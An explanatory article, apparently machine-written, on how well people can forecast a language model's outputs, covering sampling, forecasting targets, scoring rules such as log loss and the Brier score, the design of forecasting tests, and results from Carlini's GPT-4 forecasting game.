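# Can people forecast what a language model will output?

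## What it means to forecast a model's output

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly computing a probability for each possible next piece of text and choosing one. Forecasting a model's output means saying, before seeing its reply to a prompt, what the reply will be or how likely it is to have some feature. Researchers test how well people can do this by showing them a prompt, collecting their forecasts and comparing those with the model's reply.

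People who use chatbots make forecasts of this kind all the time, mostly without noticing. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes a research field on the question, gives the example of students who want to learn where a chatbot goes wrong on their homework so they trust it neither too much nor too little. A company that cleans its data with a language model has the same problem, with money at stake. It wants to use the model only where the output will be correct.

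A large separate literature uses language models to forecast elections, wars and prices, and it shares most of its terms and scoring methods with research on forecasting a model's output. Output forecasting differs in that a person or another program makes the forecast, and the model's output determines whether it was right. The word "predict" can also cause confusion, because engineers use it for what a network does when it computes its next piece of text. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) therefore uses "forecasting" for statements about a model's future behaviour and "predicting" for the network's own operation.

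### How a chat model produces a reply

The text a user types is the prompt. The company that runs the chatbot usually inserts its own text before the prompt, called the system prompt, which contains background facts and instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude website and apps do this at the start of every conversation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, revises the system prompt periodically, and the revisions do not apply to the API, which programmers use to send prompts to the model directly.

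A single line in a system prompt can change a model's answer. Claude 4.6's system prompt stated that Donald Trump was the current US president because, as the programmer Simon Willison explains on his blog, the model would otherwise deny it. The prompt for Claude 4.7, which had more recent training data, omitted the line. Anyone who forecast Claude 4.6's answer from the question alone was missing part of the input. Outsiders are usually in this position, because Anthropic publishes one version of its core system prompt, which covers only some chats.

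Software then splits the whole text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule picks one. The software adds that token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the rule picks a token that ends the reply.

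A model gets its initial probabilities from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. Fine-tuning trains the pre-trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

The selection rule matters a good deal to a forecaster. Greedy decoding, the simplest rule, always takes the most probable token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a myopic choice: the best token at each step need not add up to the most probable text, and the results are flat and prone to loops. Most models sample instead, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains. They draw the next token at random, with a setting called temperature that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. If a token has probability $p_i$, then at temperature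 $T$ its probability becomes

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If a model has only two possible next tokens, "Yes" at 0.70 and "No" at 0.30, a temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 raises "Yes" to about 0.84, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 0.60. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1 and sampling becomes greedy decoding, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) sets out.

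At any temperature above 0, every token has some chance of being selected, even one that is absurd in context. These small chances add up over a long reply. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* gives an example in which implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, the chance of drawing at least one is $1 - 0.97^{500}$, or almost exactly 1, and everything after that token depends on it. Engineers reduce this risk by excluding the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling, for instance, draws only from the k most probable tokens.

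A single prompt has a distribution of possible outputs. If two runs of the same prompt differ at an early token, the rest of their outputs can be very different, since every later token depends on the ones before it.

A tester can't always make a model repeat itself by setting the temperature to 0. Anthropic warns that identical inputs can give different outputs even at that setting, and the newest models often don't allow it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove temperature from their requests whenever reasoning is on (reasoning is text the model generates before its answer), and GPT-6 Astra has no option to turn reasoning off. Requests to Claude Fable 5.1 must set temperature to 1.0 or omit it, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the model's page at Amazon's cloud service. In August 2026 Anthropic also dropped the parameter from the main request methods of its Python software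 kit, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Anyone who forecasts one of these models is forecasting a random draw, though only repeated runs can show how much the draws differ in practice.

### From exact wording to average score

The target of a forecast is the feature of the output that the forecaster tries to predict. In *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023), a web game, players estimate how likely OpenAI's GPT-4 is to answer a question correctly. One sample question is "What is the capital of France?" The target here is correctness, but a forecaster could choose a different target for the same prompt.

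| Target | What the forecaster states |
|---|---|
| Exact text | The reply, word for word |
| Chosen answer | Which city the reply names |
| Correctness | The probability that the reply names the right city |
| Presence of a trait | The probability that the reply adds a fact the user did not ask for |
| Rate over many prompts | The share of 1,000 geography questions on which the reply adds such a fact |
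| Average score | The percentage of those 1,000 questions that the model gets right |

Forecasting a model's exact text is nearly impossible unless the reply is very short. Asked for the capital of France, a model might return the one word "Paris" or a full sentence, with or without a remark about the Seine. Suppose a reply is 20 tokens long and the most probable token at each step has a probability of 0.9. A forecaster who knew the whole distribution and predicted the most probable token at every step would get the full reply right about 12% of the time. For a 200-token reply, the chance would be below one in a billion.

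Forecasting the chosen answer removes most of this difficulty, because every wording that names Paris counts as the same result. A forecaster can be nearly certain that the model will name Paris when asked for the capital of France. Levy and colleagues also compare answers this way in their experiments, where two runs agree if their final answers match, regardless of the surrounding text.

Forecasting whether a model will be correct takes different knowledge from forecasting what it will say, though it may seem like a simpler version of the same task. A tax lawyer might foresee that a model will refuse to give a figure for an obscure deduction. A teacher might be sure that a model will get a puzzle wrong without knowing which wrong answer it will give. Forecasting correctness well requires some idea of the true answer, which Carlini provides by printing "Paris" under the question.

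Whether the reply adds an unrequested fact depends on the tendencies this particular model acquired in fine-tuning, so knowing French geography doesn't help to forecast it. Someone who has never seen the model's replies might reasonably put the chance at 50%.

Much of the randomness averages out over many prompts. If each of 1,000 independent replies has a 40% chance of including an extra fact, the share that do will be within about three percentage points of 40% about 95% of the time. A forecaster can therefore predict the rate accurately without being able to tell which replies will include the extra fact. The same is true of average scores. A rate can also describe repeated runs of one prompt. For example, one of the targets that Levy and colleagues use is the probability that another run gives the same answer as the run already observed, which they estimate from ten runs.

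In GPT-4's reply to the question about France, the city is predictable, the wording mostly isn't, and the extra facts may or may not be. Two people could read the same thousand replies, disagree about whether the model is predictable, and both be right. A claim that a model is predictable is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the target, the rule for judging it, and the version of the model. Carlini, for example, warns that the questions in his game concern GPT-4 as it was at launch, and that newer models likely behave very differently.

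I would not read the hopelessness of exact text as a defect, and neither does *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*.

According to the paper, people often want original text from a generative model and need to know only some things about it in advance. For example, a firm that commissions a marketing speech may hope for a surprising one but still want assurance that it won't offend the audience.

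### Predictable to whom, and from what information

Fixing the target is still not enough, because a pattern that one forecaster misses may be plain to another. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds this into its definition. In its simplest form, the unpredictability of a system is

$$Q = \min_{\hat p \in F_b} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, S\big(\hat p(V \mid i, s, u),\, v\big) \right]$$

Here $i$ is the prompt, $s$ the system, $u$ the user and $V$ the target, with $v$ the result that occurs. $S$ is a scoring rule that penalises bad probabilities, and $F_b$ is a family of forecasters with a limited budget $b$ of data, memory or computing power. The formula gives the average penalty for the best forecaster in the family. This penalty can differ between families or budgets, even for the same system.

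The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, each of which performs at 62.5% overall. One does worse as roads get more winding, so a rule based on that input alone forecasts its failures well. Others need a rule that combines winding roads with fog. For the last two, no simple rule based on those inputs works. How well a passenger can forecast tonight's journey therefore depends on the system, even though all six have the same average score.

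Even an ideal forecaster can't get a perfect score when the system is random. If a model gives a certain answer in 70% of runs, the best possible forecast is 70%, and its expected Brier score (the squared gap between the forecast and the result, where lower is better) is 0.21. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so complete knowledge of the model improves the score by 0.04.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay on physics and free will, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson responds to the objection that predictability depends too much on the forecaster to be a useful concept. He lets the forecaster use any technology that the laws of physics permit. He calls a system predictable if an outside observer could learn enough about it, without destroying it, to calculate well-calibrated probabilities for what it will do. This definition requires accurate probabilities,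 not certainty, so the 70% model counts as fully predictable in Aaronson's sense even though its best forecaster still has an expected squared error of 0.21.

Aaronson's standard suits his question about physics, but it is too easy to meet in tests of people. Anyone with a copy of a language model and enough computing power can run a prompt thousands of times and count how often each output appears. A test of human forecasting measures how well someone predicts without doing that, so it is essential to state what information the forecaster had.

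In the simplest setup, the forecaster gets only the prompt. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for programs that forecast whether a model will be right, calls such a program an assessor and defines it as a function that takes in a prompt and returns a probability of success without access to the model's output. Levy and colleagues also give their forecasting programs one complete run, including the reasoning, before the programs estimate what other runs would do. Human players of a guessing game have nothing comparable to the information used in *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026), which forecasts from the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, before the first token of the answer exists.

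The accuracy of a forecast depends on both the forecaster and the information available. Levy and colleagues gave the same runs to their trained programs and to two strong general models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the text. The trained programs were more accurate, so the runs contained usable information that the general models missed. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares several ways of forecasting the same set of model behaviours. Models' own answers to abstract questions about themselves averaged 0.04 on the paper's accuracy measure, where higher is better. An outside analyst with records of the model's past behaviour scored 0.30, and forecasts that used only the average behaviour of other models scored 0.53. The low score for models' own answers therefore doesn't show that the behaviours were unpredictable.

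### Why a forecast fails

People may do badly on a forecasting test because the model's output is partly random, because they have a mistaken idea of how the model behaves, or because the questions were selected in a way that favours surprising outputs. These explanations need to be separated.

Users seem to have some sense of the difference between randomness in a system and their own lack of knowledge about it. For *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), 20 online workers described what understanding an AI system meant to them, and most mentioned predictability unprompted. Based on these answers and those of another 20 workers, the paper distinguishes epistemic predictability, which concerns what the user knows, from aleatory predictability, which concerns randomness in the system. It adds a third facet, "effective" predictability, that overlaps with both. All three measure how predictable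 a system feels to a user, who may be confident and still wrong about what it will do.

When a model doesn't give the output a forecaster thought most likely, chance is the easiest explanation to check. The same prompt can be run many times to see whether the output changes. If 70% of the runs give one output and 30% give another, a forecaster who gave the first a 70% probability made no mistake, even if the run being forecast produced the second.

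When people misunderstand a model, their forecasts can be wrong even when its runs agree with one another. Suppose the model gives the same answer in nearly every run, but people give a 95% probability to a different answer, which it produces in only 5% of runs. A better forecast was possible, and the most convincing evidence of that would be a person or program that had the same information and got it right. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that no better forecast was possible, since a pattern can go unnoticed until somebody tries a new method.

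Selection is harder to spot because it can distort scores even when nothing is wrong with the model or the forecaster. Suppose a model does what people expect on 90 of 100 prompts. A sensible forecaster says 90% each time and earns an average Brier score of 0.09, which is very good. If the organiser finds most of the prompts dull and keeps all ten surprises but only ten of the others, the same forecaster scores 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 earned by saying 50% every time. Readers could detect this only from a record of how the organiser chose the prompts.

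## How to build and score a forecasting test

Suppose that before putting a chatbot on its website, a clinic wants to know whether its nurses can predict what the chatbot will tell patients. Each nurse reads a patient's message and gives a probability that the chatbot's reply will advise seeing a doctor. Someone then sends the message to the chatbot and checks the reply. A bad decision at any step can make the nurses seem better or worse at forecasting than they are, and you usually can't tell from the final score that this has happened.

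### Choosing the prompts

The best prompts for the clinic are a random sample of the messages its patients send, because the nurses' score then estimates how well they would predict the model's replies to next week's messages. Researchers without a clinic can use collections of chatbot conversations. *Context--Answer Metamodels* trains its forecasting programs on prompts from one called LMSYS, and also tests them on 2,660 prompts from a separate set called WeirdChat. But much of real use is monotonous. If the model recommends seeing a doctor in 95% of its replies, a nurse who always answers 95% gets an excellent score without reading the messages.

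Benchmarks, which are public question sets with answer keys, offer more variety and make grading easy. *PredictaBoard* randomly splits 11,383 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark into fixed parts, some for training its assessors and some for testing them. Because the split is fixed, nobody can pick the test questions after seeing which ones a favourite forecaster gets right. But benchmark answers are public, and a model that has trained on them may correctly answer a question so hard that any sensible forecaster would expect it to fail. Levy and colleagues dealt with this by forecasting OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model with publicly released training data, which let them build questions from material they knew was not in that data.

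Some organisers look for prompts on which the model will do something odd. This is a good way to show that people have a wrong idea about a model, but it distorts any measure of how often people forecast wrongly.

A different problem arises when forecasters see a model's answer to one question and forecast its answer to a related one, because the organiser has to find or invent the related question. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. Inserting random words produces nonsense, and changing one detail at a time misses how details combine. If the second question is too different from the first, forecasters need information that the first answer doesn't give them. In an example the paper takes from earlier work, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. Forecasters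 can't tell from this whether the model will also answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, because they don't know what weight it assigns to the bill. Mayne and colleagues instead used pairs of real records, such as those of two heart patients who differ in at most two respects.

These choices can determine the result. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that how much a model's explanation helped forecasters depended strongly on how the follow-up questions were generated. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that two models' ordinary self-explanations did not help forecasting programs, whereas Mayne and colleagues had found that such explanations did help. The paper suggests that the difference in tasks may explain the conflicting results.

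### Fixing the model and the forecaster's information

The organiser should record the model's exact version, system prompt and settings, as well as the date, and should store the replies. Levy and colleagues, for example, report running their models at temperature 0.6 and sampling each token from only the most probable ones that together hold 95% of the probability. They could also keep copies of the models, because the developers let anyone download them. A company that tests a commercial chatbot has no such copy, and its customers may be using a different model by the time it publishes its results. Anyone who now plays Carlini's GPT-4 game based on experience with current chatbots is predicting what those chatbots would output instead of what GPT-4 did.

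A nurse who sees only the patient's message has to rely on her general idea of the chatbot. If the clinic first shows her some of the chatbot's past replies, it is testing how well she learns from examples. Mayne and colleagues usually showed their forecasting programs the model's answer to a similar question, but withheld it in one variation. The smallest model they studied, Qwen3-0.6B, gave nearly the same answer to every question in a dataset, so a program that saw one earlier answer had most of what it needed to predict the next one. Researchers can also show forecasters the model's explanation of its answer and compare forecasts made with and without it, as a later section discusses.

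If the nurses have live access to the chatbot, they can reasonably practise on other messages but must not send it the test messages. *PredictaBoard* lets its assessors use the network's activations on the prompt but withholds the output, partly because a persuasive wrong answer could mislead them.

Forecasters can also have information that the organiser doesn't know about. In *Are language models good at making predictions?*, the blogger dynomight (2023) put 5,000 questions to GPT-4 about events after its stated training cutoff. A reader asked whether later knowledge might have got into the model anyway, and dynomight replied that there was no way to check. Similarly, a new language model that forecasts an old one may have been trained on the old one's replies, which people have been posting on the web for years. A person may also have read about a famous failure, in which case a correct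 forecast shows only that they remember it.

### Asking for a probability

Asking nurses for a yes or no is simpler, but it doesn't distinguish a nurse who is 55% sure from one who is 99% sure. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2021), the mathematician David Aldous calls counting correct yes-or-no predictions an extremely inefficient way to compare forecasters. In Carlini's game, players give a number between 0 and 1 and are warned against overconfidence.

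Hong and Roth asked people for a yes-or-no guess, a confidence rating from 1 to 5, and a short written reason. They described the model as a "robot" and told participants to predict its answer, not to give their own view of the correct one. That instruction is worth copying because people can easily slip from one to the other. The confidence scale is less useful for scoring, since the usual scoring rules require probabilities and someone would first have to decide what probability a rating of 4 represents.

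An organiser can ask for comparisons instead of numbers. In one test, *Strangers to Themselves* describes two situations to a model and asks in which it would be more likely to take a certain action. People may find such questions easier too, but the answers only rank the situations. A forecaster could get every comparison right and still think a rare action is common.

The wording of the question must also make clear what the probability refers to. Suppose a nurse thinks the chatbot will advise seeing a doctor on 80% of runs. She should say 80% if the question is about the next run, but close to 100% if it is about the chatbot's most common advice.

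When a language model is the forecaster, its forecasts are also partly random. Janna Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on questions about world events from the forecasting site Metaculus. She asked each model for five separate forecasts per question and averaged them.

### Running the model and judging the replies

One run per prompt is enough to estimate a forecaster's average score over many prompts, because lucky and unlucky runs cancel out. But it isn't enough to separate the forecaster's errors from the model's randomness. Mayne and colleagues collected one output per input for their main results. They then ran two of the models repeatedly to work out how well a forecaster would have scored by always naming the model's most likely answer.

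Even ten runs per prompt, the number Levy and colleagues used, give only a rough estimate of how often an answer recurs. If the true rate is 80%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 10}$, or about 13 percentage points, and there is an 11% chance that all ten runs give the same answer, which would make the prompt look perfectly predictable. With 100 runs, the standard error falls to four points.

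Organisers often discard some prompts at this stage. Levy and colleagues left out a prompt if their software could extract an answer from fewer than five of its runs. For one task, which measured the effect of deleting part of the prompt, they also required at least seven of the ten original runs to agree, so that they would be less likely to mistake chance variation for an effect of the deletion. This filter is sensible, but the resulting scores describe only prompts on which the model is fairly stable.

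Someone must then decide how to classify each reply. For multiple-choice questions, an answer key is enough. Free text is harder, even when the answers are short. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) scored forecasts of short answers both by exact match with the model's answer and by word overlap. If the model answers "1263" and the forecast is "in 1263", the forecast scores 0 for exact match and 0.67 for word overlap. The overlap score combines the share of the forecast's words that appear in the answer with the share of the answer's words that appear in the forecast.

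The clinic's replies are even harder to score. "You might want to have that looked at if it gets worse" may or may not count as advice to see a doctor. The clinic should write its scoring rule before anyone reads the replies, include some borderline examples, and have two people apply it separately. If they often disagree, the clinic can't tell whether a low score is due to poor forecasts by the nurses or a vague question.

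Many researchers now use a language model as the grader, as *Context--Answer Metamodels* does with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. A model can grade thousands of replies, but it needs as precise a rule as a person does. In one test, *Strangers to Themselves* has a fixed second model write conversations with up to five user turns and then judge whether the tested model took the action anywhere in the exchange, so a model that first refuses and later gives in counts as having taken it. People should still check a sample of the grader's decisions. It is also better to use different models as forecaster and grader, since a model doing both might misread a reply as matching its forecast.

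### Log loss and the Brier score

Let $q$ be the forecast probability that something happens, and let $o$ be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two usual scores for one forecast are

$$\text{log loss} = -\,o\ln q - (1-o)\ln(1-q), \qquad \text{Brier score} = (q-o)^2$$

A test's overall score is the average over all its forecasts, and lower is better for both. Aldous notes that tournaments use a version of the Brier score that is twice as large, so a forecast of 50% earns 0.5 instead of 0.25. Brier scores from different papers can be compared directly only if the papers use the same version.

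Now take a model that answers "yes" to a certain question on 80% of runs. If the true probability is $p$, the expected scores are

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log loss}] = -p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{Brier}] = p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

With $p = 0.8$, three forecasters who give different probabilities of "yes" can expect the following scores.

| Forecast of "yes" | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score |
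|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.160 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.196 |

The forecaster who says 99% is right that "yes" is the more likely answer but far too sure of it. This forecast does much worse than a 50% forecast under log loss, but clearly better under the Brier score. The difference comes from the one run in five on which the model answers "no". On that run, the 99% forecast has a log loss of 4.61, compared with 0.69 for the 50% forecast, whereas the Brier score for a single forecast can never be more than 1. Even a 100% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.20 here, better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, but its log loss is infinite the first time the answer is "no". Under log loss, any forecast above about 96.4% has a worse expected score than a 50% forecast.

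The first row is also the best that anyone can do. The slope of the expected log loss with respect to the forecast is

$$\frac{d}{dq}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{log loss}] = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

This is negative when $q$ is below $p$ and positive when $q$ is above it, so the expected loss falls until the forecast reaches 0.8 and rises after that. Its lowest value is $-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2$, which is 0.500. Even a forecaster with a complete copy of the model could not get a lower expected loss, because the next draw would still be random. The expected Brier score is also lowest at 0.8, where the term $(q-p)^2$ is zero and 0.160 remains. Both scoring rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

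The lowest expected score a forecaster can reach, or noise ceiling, depends on the prompts. If the model gives one of two possible answers 80% of the time on half the prompts in a test, and always gives the same answer to each of the others, the best expected log loss is 0.250. A group that averages 0.55 has done badly on that test, but would have been close to the best possible score if every prompt had been an 80% prompt. Organisers can estimate the ceiling from repeated runs, but the rate observed in a few runs tends to be more extreme than the true rate. For an 80% prompt, the best Brier score estimated from ten runs is 0.144 on average, while the true value is 0.160. Multiplying the estimate by 10/9 removes this bias.

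Log loss is the better choice if the clinic most fears a nurse who is certain and wrong, but it is also much more sensitive to grading mistakes. Suppose the chatbot never gives a certain kind of advice and a nurse puts the chance at 1%. Her expected log loss is 0.010. If the grader wrongly reports the advice in 5% of replies, her expected log loss rises to 0.240, almost entirely because of the grading errors. The same errors raise her expected Brier score from 0.0001 to about 0.049, which is still good.

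### Calibration and telling cases apart

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Good calibration alone is weak evidence of skill. If a model answers 90% of the easy half of a test correctly and 50% of the hard half, it gets 70% right overall. A forecaster who can't tell the easy questions from the hard ones can then be perfectly calibrated by saying 70% for every question.

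The Brier score divides into two parts that reflect this. If group $k$ contains $n_k$ forecasts that all gave the probability $f_k$, and the model was right on a share $\bar o_k$ of them, then over $N$ forecasts

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\,(f_k-\bar o_k)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k\,\bar o_k(1-\bar o_k)$$

The first part measures calibration error. The second, which dynomight calls refinement, shrinks as the forecaster gets better at separating likely successes from likely failures. Here are three forecasters on the imaginary test.

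| Forecasts (easy / hard) | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 90% / 50% | 0 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| 99% / 60% | 0.009 | 0.170 | 0.179 |

The third forecaster is overconfident on both halves but still scores better than the first, whose calibration is perfect. Overconfidence is also much easier to fix. Someone who learns that their 99% forecasts come true 90% of the time can say 90% in future, but adjusting the numbers won't help someone who gives every question the same forecast. On the results page of his game, Carlini tells overconfident players that they would have scored better with the same accuracy if they had been less confident.

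Researchers also use a number called AUROC to measure only how well a forecaster tells cases apart. It is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to a randomly chosen one that it got wrong, with ties counting as half. The first forecaster in the table scores 0.5, the same as random guessing, and the other two score 0.74. *PredictaBoard* uses AUROC to compare forecasts of different models because a perfect forecaster scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5 however often the model succeeds. AUROC ignores calibration, so a nurse who says 2% for the hard cases and 3% for the easy ones gets full credit for her ranking.

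Checking calibration takes a lot of data. dynomight sorted GPT-4's forecasts into ranges five percentage points wide and found it overconfident, since events it put at 80% happened only about 60 to 75% of the time. Splitting the 5,000 forecasts by 16 topics as well gave 320 groups, or about 16 forecasts per group. With that few, an observed rate near 50% has a standard error of 12.5 points, so dynomight rightly describes the lines for single topics as noisy. A test with 50 questions can detect gross overconfidence but not much else about calibration.

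### What a forecaster should have to beat

Always saying 50% is a very weak baseline. If the model gets 90% of the questions right, someone who always says 90% gets a Brier score of 0.09 and a log loss of 0.325. A nurse with a Brier score of 0.15 easily beats the 50% baseline but does worse than this constant forecast. *PredictaBoard* therefore also reports a score devised by the statistician Robert Winkler, on which a perfect forecaster gets 1, one who always states the model's average success rate gets 0, and anyone worse than that gets a negative number. For a fair comparison with people, the average should come from other prompts, because the nurses don't know the test's own average in advance.

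Base rates and question difficulty differ between tests, so a baseline has to come from the same questions. Lu reports a Brier score of 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3, which is better than the 0.149 one earlier study found for a crowd of human forecasters and worse than the 0.121 another found. Each study used its own set of questions, and Lu warns that such scores are not directly comparable.

Forecasters who are asked which answer a model will choose can often score well by predicting the correct one. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no medical questions. A nurse who knows the correct answers but nothing about language models can predict 90 of the model's answers by giving her own. Her high score doesn't show whether she understands the model. To show that she does, she would have to predict some of its ten mistakes without also predicting many that it doesn't make.

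The clinic should compare forecasters on all 100 questions, though it can report results separately for the ten that the model got wrong. If it scored only those ten, the nurse would score zero, and someone who expects the model to be wrong every time would get full marks.

In tests with follow-up questions, the obvious rule is to predict that the model will repeat its last answer. In their yes-or-no study, Hong and Roth measured how often forecasters did this by counting the forecasts that matched the model's first answer. They looked separately at cases where the first answer was wrong, in which they consider repeating it clearly undesirable. But the rule can be hard to beat. Without an explanation, the five forecasting programs that Mayne and colleagues used predicted a change in 17 to 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. If the model keeps its answer on 80% of follow-up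 questions, the rule is right 80% of the time. A forecaster who catches every real change but wrongly predicts a change in 30% of the unchanged cases is right $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2$, or 76%, of the time.

Choosing questions with a mix of correct answers is a good precaution against simple forecasting rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's answers will be mixed too. When Mayne and colleagues did this, Qwen3-0.6B still gave nearly the same answer to every question. Anyone who had noticed that could have predicted its answers well without reading the questions.

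### How many questions it takes

Suppose a behaviour appears in 45% of the model's replies. One nurse forecasts 45% for every prompt, which is correct, and another forecasts 55%. Whichever scoring rule the clinic uses, the second nurse scores better if the behaviour appears in more than half of the test replies. The binomial distribution gives the probability of that. A reader proposed this calculation for 51 and 201 questions in a comment on Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, and it is quick to repeat for 11.

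| Questions | Chance that the worse forecaster wins |
|---|---|
| 11 | 37% |
| 51 | 24% |
| 201 | 8% |

The first nurse's expected Brier score is better by 0.01 per question, but on any single question the two nurses' scores differ by 0.1, in favor of either one. The expected gap reaches twice its standard error after about 400 questions. A test with a few dozen prompts would often rank these nurses in the wrong order, even though errors of ten points are not trivial.

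The problem gets worse with many forecasters. Aldous simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The best contestants all made almost the same forecasts, so they got almost the same score. Among the many slightly worse ones, a few happened to err in the direction of what occurred. When Aldous made every contestant less accurate, the better ones won more often, though still less reliably than one might expect.

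His simulation assumes that contestants' errors are independent. That seems unlikely for people who forecast a language model, since they have read the same articles and may share wrong ideas about it. Shared errors would make the ranking depend less on luck. They would also make the group's average forecast worse, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between people.

Real tournaments have these limits too. Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the best of 44 forecasting programs on 122 shared questions about world events. The professionals did better, but a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time between equally good forecasters (p = 0.079).

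Researchers who study world events may have to settle for small samples because they must wait for the events. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used language-model agents to write and resolve 1,499 such questions, but still had to wait several months for the answers. A model's output arrives within seconds or minutes, so the main limit is the nurses' time. The clinic can spread the work by giving different prompts to different nurses, as long as each prompt goes to enough of them for a fair comparison. Extra runs are easy but can't replace extra prompts. A thousand runs of ten prompts give a very precise measure of the model's behavior on those ten only, and rewording one message ten times adds little to the sample.

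Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* recommends committing to a method of comparison in advance. For the clinic, that means writing down the scoring rule, the baselines, the number of prompts and the grounds for excluding any of them before it sees any replies. The forecaster who said 99% about the 80% model does worse than a coin on log loss but better on the Brier score, so a clinic that chose the rule afterwards could use this result to show that people forecast either badly or well.

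## The GPT-4 forecasting game

Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, put his GPT-4 forecasting game on his website in August 2023, five months after OpenAI released the model. He had the impression that most people who speak confidently about the abilities and limits of language models don't know what current models can do, and he invited them to test themselves. For each of 28 questions, players give the probability that GPT-4 will succeed, then see how it did before going on to the next.

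Newer models have replaced GPT-4, so the scores are a poor guide to how well people would forecast a current model. They are still worth studying because researchers have rarely asked members of the public to put probabilities on a particular model's answers and then scored the forecasts.

### The scores

At the end of the game, players see their log loss on each question next to the average loss of the other players. These averages, sorted from lowest to highest, come from a copy of Carlini's results page saved in July 2026.

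| Question | Average loss | Question | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 0.118 | Card deck puzzle | 1.498 |
| Integration by parts | 0.558 | Seconds trivia | 1.543 |
| Turing poem | 0.719 | Elemental sentence | 1.545 |
| US flag drawing | 0.727 | Bushu-suru | 1.561 |
| Tic-tac-toe game | 0.834 | When rabbits eat bears | 1.686 |
| Base-64 encoded Python | 0.901 | Happy Birthday | 1.780 |
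| US state population | 0.942 | Prompt injection | 1.791 |
| Pancakes ingredients | 0.997 | Restaurant bill | 1.809 |
| Password | 1.016 | Timezone travel | 1.862 |
| Crossword clues | 1.183 | Words from letters | 1.978 |
| Car clusters | 1.230 | JavaScript removal | 2.074 |
| GPT-2 theory of mind | 1.264 | Drawing hello | 2.143 |
| Chess best move | 1.393 | Tic-tac-toe best move | 2.219 |
| Wordle | 1.476 | ASCII hello | 2.394 |

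The average loss over all 28 questions is 1.40. A player who left every forecast at the game's starting value of 50% would have had an average loss of 0.693. Players did better than that, on average, on only two questions, the capital of France and integration by parts (a method from calculus). Each question's average is still within 0.022 of its value in a copy of Carlini's page saved in March 2026.

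A loss of 1.40 is easier to picture as a probability. If $q_i$ is the probability a player gave to what happened on forecast $i$, the average log loss over $n$ forecasts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln q_i \;=\; -\ln\left[(q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n)^{1/n}\right]$$

The quantity in square brackets is the geometric mean of the probabilities, and a loss of 1.40 makes it $e^{-1.40}$, or about 25%. The players therefore scored the same as someone who gives the actual result a 25% chance every time. Their typical forecast could have been higher, because small numbers pull a geometric mean down. For example, the geometric mean of 99.9% and 0.1% is about 3%, while the ordinary average is 50%.

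### Why players missed

Two of the questions are about tic-tac-toe. In one, GPT-4 has to choose O's best next move on a given board. In the other, it has to write a complete web page in JavaScript where a person can play against a computer that moves first and never loses. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, used these questions to show how uneven GPT-4's abilities were. The blog post *chatGPT 4o Leaves Ethan Mollick in the Dust* (2025) reproduces his passage about them.

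GPT-4 wrote a working web page in one go but got the tic-tac-toe move wrong. The blog post also includes what seems to be a later answer from GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, which lays out the board. X holds both bottom corners and the right-hand square of the middle row, and O holds the centre and the top right corner. O has to take the square between the bottom corners to stop X from completing that row. GPT-4 chose the middle square of the top row instead, which gives O two in a column but lets X win on the next move.

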